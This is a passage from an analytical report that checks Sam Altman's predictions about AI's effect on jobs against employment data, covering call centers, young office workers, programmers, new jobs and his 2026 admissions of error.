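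Neither number is a reliable forecast, because the rate may change. Revelio Labs found that the declines had deepened and that the latest was the steepest so far. If the annual loss stayed at 2 percent for two years and then doubled every two years, to 4, 8, 16 percent and so on, more than 90 percent of the jobs would be gone in eleven years. That could happen if bots become reliable enough for companies to stop keeping people as a backup. The decline could also slow down, because companies automate the easiest calls first. Two years of falling headcount aren't enough to tell whether the decline will speed up or slow down.

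The July 2025 employment claim only just qualifies as partly borne out. Jobs are disappearing faster than the baseline, which is enough for that verdict because the claim gave no date. But the loss so far is a small fraction of what "totally gone" requires. Even the most pessimistic forecasts cited by Value the Markets were that half of call center jobs would disappear within a decade.

### Growth in the Philippines

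The Philippines is one of the main places where American companies send support work, and its industry still reports growth. Contact centers and related business services employed 1.68 million people there in 2025, about 4 percent more than in 2024, according to industry figures in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). In *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan puts the increase at roughly 60,000 workers.

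This is evidence against an immediate collapse, but it doesn't refute Altman's prediction. More than half of 2025 had passed before he spoke to the Federal Reserve, and the total includes back-office workers who never talk to customers. Punongbayan also points out that firms can cut some positions while adding others, and might have hired even more people without AI. The wider outsourcing industry once aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Punongbayan thinks the reduction may partly correct an overambitious target, which would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year.

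The Philippine figures are hard to reconcile with those of Revelio Labs, which found that call center employment had stalled or declined in middle-income countries since ChatGPT's launch. The Philippines could be doing better than its competitors. The Philippine figures also come from an industry association with a reason to sound optimistic, while Revelio's are a private firm's estimate of worldwide headcount.

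### Why job counts don't measure automation

Some American support jobs have moved abroad rather than disappeared. Philippine call center employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025 while large US companies cut thousands of support roles at home, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. AI may encourage this by making it easier to work across languages. A US bill and proposals from the telecommunications regulator aim to keep call centers in America. If these measures succeed, US support employment could rise for reasons unrelated to what bots can do.

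Moving a job abroad doesn't change the world total, so the global decline is better evidence of automation than the American one. Revelio Labs also compared call centers with other office work in the same middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT, but then call centers fell behind while other white-collar work kept growing. A weak economy should have hurt both. AI is an obvious possible cause, although better websites and apps could also have reduced the number of calls.

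Cheaper support may also increase the number of contacts. Customers who would once have given up after an hour on hold might ask for help more often if they get an answer immediately. Altman made a similar argument about doctors when he told Hooper that an hour in a waiting room was a sign of too few doctors, or of doctors who weren't productive enough. A minute later he complained about spending hours on hold, but he didn't apply the argument there. The research firm Cavell, cited by Roche, expected demand for contact center agents to grow from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029. Punongbayan is less sure, because demand might grow only slightly while AI lets each worker handle more. He cites a study in which AI assistance helped support agents resolve 15 percent more issues an hour.

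A made-up company shows how these effects can combine. It has 100 support agents in Ohio. A bot starts handling 40 percent of customer contacts, so the company needs only 60 agents. Quicker service then raises the number of contacts by half, and the company needs 90 agents. It moves 30 of those jobs to Manila. Its support employment has fallen by 40 percent in the United States and 10 percent worldwide, and has risen by 30 jobs in the Philippines. An observer could not work out how much of the work the bot does from any one of these changes.

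Staff turnover makes job losses hard to see because employers can replace people with bots as they leave, without firing anyone. Roughly half of customer service agents leave within a year, according to McKinsey figures cited by Value the Markets. A call center that lost half its staff every year and replaced none of them would be three-quarters smaller after two years. Employment has fallen only a few percent a year, which suggests that employers still need to replace most of the people who leave. Turnover also explains why the Bureau of Labor Statistics could project about 389,400 openings a year for customer service representatives between 2021 and 2031, a figure reproduced by Truity, while expecting the occupation to shrink.

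Fewer openings mostly hurt people who haven't been hired yet. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Stanford study of US workers, found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, employment fell substantially among 22- to 25-year-olds but held steady or grew among more experienced workers.

Altman told Carlson that "a lot" of current customer-service workers would lose their jobs, not just that there would be fewer jobs. Some have, as at Salesforce, so the forecast was partly right. But much of the decline in jobs could have come from companies not replacing people who quit, and Altman didn't say how many workers he meant by "a lot".

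People who leave call centers, whether by choice or not, rarely move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

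## Scoring the claims about office jobs, programmers and new work

Customer support is the only occupation whose decline Altman has predicted with much confidence. His other forecasts are about programmers, AI agents or jobs in general. Most have no date, and he usually added that new jobs would appear.

National figures show no collapse in employment. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the government's monthly jobs report, compared with about 3.6 percent when ChatGPT came out four years earlier. But *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Employers are firing few people but also hiring few, so people with jobs are mostly keeping them while those looking for their first job have a hard time.

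### Jobs that "definitely" go away

In 2023 the journalist Ross Andersen asked Altman whether powerful AI would assist office workers or replace them. Altman replied that many people in the field pretend nobody will ever be replaced. "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," he said in Andersen's *Atlantic* profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* He didn't say how many jobs would go away or when.

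This forecast was borne out, but it was a very safe one. A few hundred lost jobs would have been enough to confirm it, and Salesforce alone cut thousands of support jobs.

The number of jobs lost to AI is harder to establish. Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month.

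The count may be too high because companies choose what to blame. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to falling sales or careless hiring, and Altman himself has accused companies of using AI as an excuse. Some firms also cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts, said in April 2026 that the budget for these jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work, according to Lichtenberg. If a company fires ten marketers to buy computing power and nobody takes over their work, it has cut ten jobs to pay for AI without replacing any of the marketers with it.

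Challenger's monthly figures are also erratic. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but for only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to do office work can't have fallen enough in five months to explain that drop, so much of it must come from when companies announce cuts and how they explain them.

But the count also leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that managers never advertise, and teams that shrink as people quit, as Lichtenberg points out. Goldman's model, which is meant to include these, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That is more than twice the average number of attributed layoffs, though over a year it adds up to less than 0.1 percent of US payrolls. The model's figure is less certain than a count because it depends on an estimate of what employment would have been without AI.

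Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that Dong wrote that AI's effect on the labor market has become "increasingly visible". Goldman's August research had described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. Wilkins doubts that automation explains all of the layoffs, because there is little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive.

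Goldman expects AI displacement to have a larger impact after 2027 (Cameron, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). It projects that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and Briggs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If he is right, low unemployment in a growing economy is weak evidence of what will happen in the next recession.

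### The missing young workers

The strongest evidence that AI has affected office jobs comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for about one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* uses its records to compare employment within each age group in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The August 2026 revision, with data through June, found no evidence of widespread displacement. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

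The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed occupations, according to the abstract reproduced in *The AI Canaries in the Job Market* (2025). *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the gap has widened steadily since then.

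The 19 percent gap compares employment in exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of the exposed jobs disappeared. If employment in less exposed occupations grew by 10 percent, exposed employment would have fallen by 11 percent (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). The same gap would appear without any decline in exposed employment if the less exposed occupations grew by about 23 percent.

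Fortune (2026) reports that critics have offered other explanations, including higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and lingering effects of the pandemic. Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management thinks young people are struggling because employers are hiring so few people overall. Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study, replied that "whatever it is, it's not going away."

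That is a good answer to anyone who blames the pandemic, but not to Slok, because a weak hiring market can also last for years. The study's controls are more persuasive. They adjust for shocks to individual firms, so a company that cuts all its departments equally when borrowing gets expensive can't produce the gap. High interest rates could still produce the gap if companies cut junior technical jobs first in response.

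By contrast, researchers at the University of Maryland and the job-data firm LinkUp studied 155 million US job advertisements and found no sign through late 2025 that AI had reduced overall demand for new staff, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026). The share of advertisements aimed at new graduates rose from 11.7 percent at the end of 2022 to 12.6 percent three years later. But these figures cover every occupation, so more openings for nurses could hide fewer for programmers, and not every advertisement leads to a hire.

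### Why other studies find nothing

Two other well-known studies found almost no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale University uses the monthly US household survey to track the share of workers in each occupation. It measures change as the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the mix of November 2022. If clerks fell from 20 to 18 percent of the workforce, nurses rose from 10 to 12 percent and nothing else changed, the measure would be 2 percent. In October 2025, the Budget Lab reported that the mix was changing only slightly faster, by about one percentage point, than it had when the internet spread, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT's release.

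In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, compares chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. Their earnings and hours didn't change, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

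These results can all be right. Suppose an accounting firm keeps its 50 experienced accountants but stops hiring the five trainees it used to take on each year. The Danish comparison would show no effect, because the accountants' pay and hours would not have changed. The Yale measure would barely change, because accountants would make up nearly the same share of the workforce. The Stanford study would show the fall in the number of trainees.

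If young people in exposed occupations make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall among them is about 0.4 percent of all jobs. That can seriously harm graduates' job prospects without changing the unemployment rate much. The Danish records also ended in 2024, about a year and a half before the latest ADP data, and AI systems improved a great deal in between.

Together, the studies suggest that AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some office jobs, but that most people who already have those jobs have kept them.

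### Seventy-five years of change at once

Altman told Carlson that someone had recently given him a historical average: about half of jobs change significantly every 75 years. His "controversial take" was that a lot of this change would now happen in a short period. He also said he had no idea whether the number was true, and that long-run turnover wouldn't be dramatically different from the historical rate (The Singju Post, 2025). His forecast was therefore about timing, with a burst of change followed by a quieter period.

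If 50 percent of jobs change in 75 years, about 0.9 percent change each year. If half of that change, a quarter of all jobs, happened in ten years, the rate would be about 2.8 percent a year, three times as fast. The Yale results don't show an acceleration of that size, but they only record people changing occupation. Altman also meant jobs that keep their name while the work changes, and no regular survey counts those.

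This forecast is too vague to score. "A lot" could mean a tenth of the change or nine-tenths, and a "short period" could be five years or 25.

### Agents in the workforce

Altman's January 2025 forecast about AI agents is easier to check because he gave a year. He wrote that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". On a podcast released the same day, he described agents that could do what would normally take a whole organization many years (Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter*). He gave no date for those agents.

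The first half of the forecast came true. In 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which could use a web browser, and Codex, which could work through programming tasks on its own. Competitors had similar products, and software companies used them for paid work.

The second half has much less support. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 23 percent of respondents said their organization was expanding its use of agents in at least one part of the business, and 39 percent said it was experimenting with them. But few companies could show that agents had changed how much they produced.

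Altman's later comments also suggest that 2025 was too early for anything like an AI employee. In July 2026 he divided AI products into three stages: chatbots, coding agents, and agents that work independently for long periods, such as AI employees and colleagues. The third stage was still to come, according to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of his interview.

The verdict is "partly borne out". Agents started doing real work in 2025, mostly in software, but most companies' output didn't change materially. The miss is less serious because Altman said only that such a change "may" happen.

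### Programmers who earn three times as much

By the end of the Federal Reserve talk, Altman was treating programmers' reports of a tenfold productivity gain as fact. According to the transcript, he then suggested that each programmer might write ten times as much software and "make three times as much" money, because the world wants a hundred or even a thousand times more software.

He had made a similar argument in June 2023, when he said that tripling every developer's efficiency wouldn't come close to meeting demand (Mollman 2023). The argument holds only if demand for software grows faster than programmers' productivity. If programmers become ten times as productive, the world will need ten times as many of them if customers want 100 times as much software, but half as many if customers want only five times as much. Nobody knows how much software people will want once it is cheap. Seven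 weeks after the Federal Reserve talk, Altman told Carlson he was unsure whether the number of programming jobs would grow or shrink.

There was already reason to doubt the tenfold figure. Twelve days before Altman spoke, the research group METR published a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but thought it had made them about 20 percent faster. The trial was small and today's tools are far better, so it isn't a guide to productivity in 2026, but it does show that programmers' own estimates, which Altman was relying on, can be badly wrong.

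In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that over ten years employment would grow 17 percent for software developers and testers and fall 10 percent for "computer programmers", a much smaller occupation that mostly involves writing code to other people's designs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in mid-2026 that the number of software engineers had grown by about 10 percent in a year, according to 新智元. If that is right, employment is growing far faster than the bureau projected. But Huang sells the chips that run AI, and he was arguing that AI doesn't destroy jobs.

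Growth in the whole profession can hide a decline among beginners. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025.

Software developers' pay hasn't come close to tripling. The median US developer earned $133,080 in May 2024, 0.6 percent more than a year earlier. Tripling that would bring it to about $400,000. Because the US has about 1.7 million developers, a raise that large would by itself lift average US pay by 3 or 4 percent, about as much as pay for all workers has been rising in a year.

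The evidence partly supports the claim that programmers would produce far more, since AI now writes much of their code, but a general tenfold gain remains unproven. The evidence so far does not support the claim about pay.

### New jobs for old

Altman's most consistent forecast is that new jobs will replace the old ones. According to Parr's *AI Will Destroy Jobs*, he told Congress in 2023 that there would be "far greater jobs on the other side of this". He told Andersen he didn't know what the new jobs would be, but thought people would always want human teachers. Andersen found that hard to reconcile with Altman's enthusiasm for AI tutors.

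Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs since 2022 beyond the normal trend for construction. That is more than the 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI, but it doesn't establish that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed, because the construction figure is a model's estimate and the layoff count excludes any job losses that companies didn't blame on AI. The construction jobs are also temporary, and they aren't a new kind of work. A graphic designer who has just been laid off could not easily become an electrician.

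Other signs of new work are modest. In the Maryland and LinkUp data, jobs involving AI rose from 0.22 percent of US job advertisements in early 2018 to 1.13 percent in late 2025. Americans also filed a record 5.7 million applications to start businesses in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*), though many new businesses never employ anyone.

The people who lose jobs may not get the new ones. In August 2025 Altman said he worried less about 22-year-olds than about a 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain (The Singju Post, 2025). Goldman's research, reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), gives him some support. Workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest after AI-related layoffs, and their job searches take about five weeks longer. But he also said that a new graduate should feel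 like "the luckiest kid in all of history". That doesn't fit the Stanford results, because young people seem to have more trouble than older people getting hired.

The evidence partly supports this forecast. New work has appeared and unemployment is low, although most economists would have expected low unemployment anyway. Nobody has shown that the new jobs are generally better, or that they go to people who lost their jobs to AI.

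### "Delighted to be wrong"

In May 2026 Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026). He added that the risk "still may" materialize.

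It is hard to find a public forecast by Altman that matches this confession. The well-known prediction about entry-level jobs came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of them within one to five years. Altman disagreed with that estimate at a live recording of the *Hard Fork* podcast in June 2025, saying society has too much inertia to change so fast. When Cleo Abram raised the same prediction in an interview that August, Altman said some classes of jobs would go away but gave no figure for entry-level work. His warnings in 2023 were also general. "We are really going to have to do something about this transition," he said that October, according to Fortune (2023).

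Altman seems to have been wrong about something he expected privately. Because he never forecast it publicly, the error can't count against his public record, and he shouldn't get credit for admitting it. He may also have conceded too much, because the evidence of an effect on jobs is strongest for entry-level office work.

His second admission has the same problem. In August 2026 he said he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, with the software business "up for grabs right away". He said he had been wrong about the speed because "the economy just has so much inertia", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. But in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release, he said publicly that current systems were "not very good at all at doing whole jobs", as Mollman reported, which was a good description of what followed.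 He had also already cited inertia in 2025, when he argued against Amodei.

The other reason he gave in May was his own experience. He had let an AI answer his messages under the label "this is Sam's AI", then went back to answering some himself because he found that people care about dealing with a person. This is weak evidence about the labor market, because people who write to Altman care more about who answers than customers asking for a refund do.

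Altman hasn't abandoned the larger forecast. According to Fore, he said at Stanford in October 2026 that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, but that this would take longer than many expect.

### The share sale

The timing of the May remarks looks convenient for OpenAI, which was preparing to file for a stock market listing within weeks and may have been aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to the same Claims Journal report. A company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to calm voters and regulators worried about job losses.

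A defender could reply, with some justification, that the evidence had changed. Three and a half years had passed since ChatGPT's launch without mass unemployment, and anyone who had expected large losses should have revised that expectation. But the most recent data weren't reassuring, because employers blamed AI for more job cuts that May than in any previous month, and the gap for young workers was still growing.

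A better defense is that his tone changed less than the headlines suggested. He had been promising better jobs since 2023, and he rejected Amodei's estimate in June 2025, about four months before Reuters reported on plans for a listing. He also kept making remarks that a cautious company would avoid, such as his March 2026 warning about workers struggling to compete with computer chips.

In September Altman called OpenAI's share sale "ill-timed" and put it off until at least 2027 (Shontell, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell*). His Stanford remarks a month later were still milder than "totally, totally gone". This is slight evidence against the idea that he softened his forecasts only for the sale, although OpenAI still has shares to sell.
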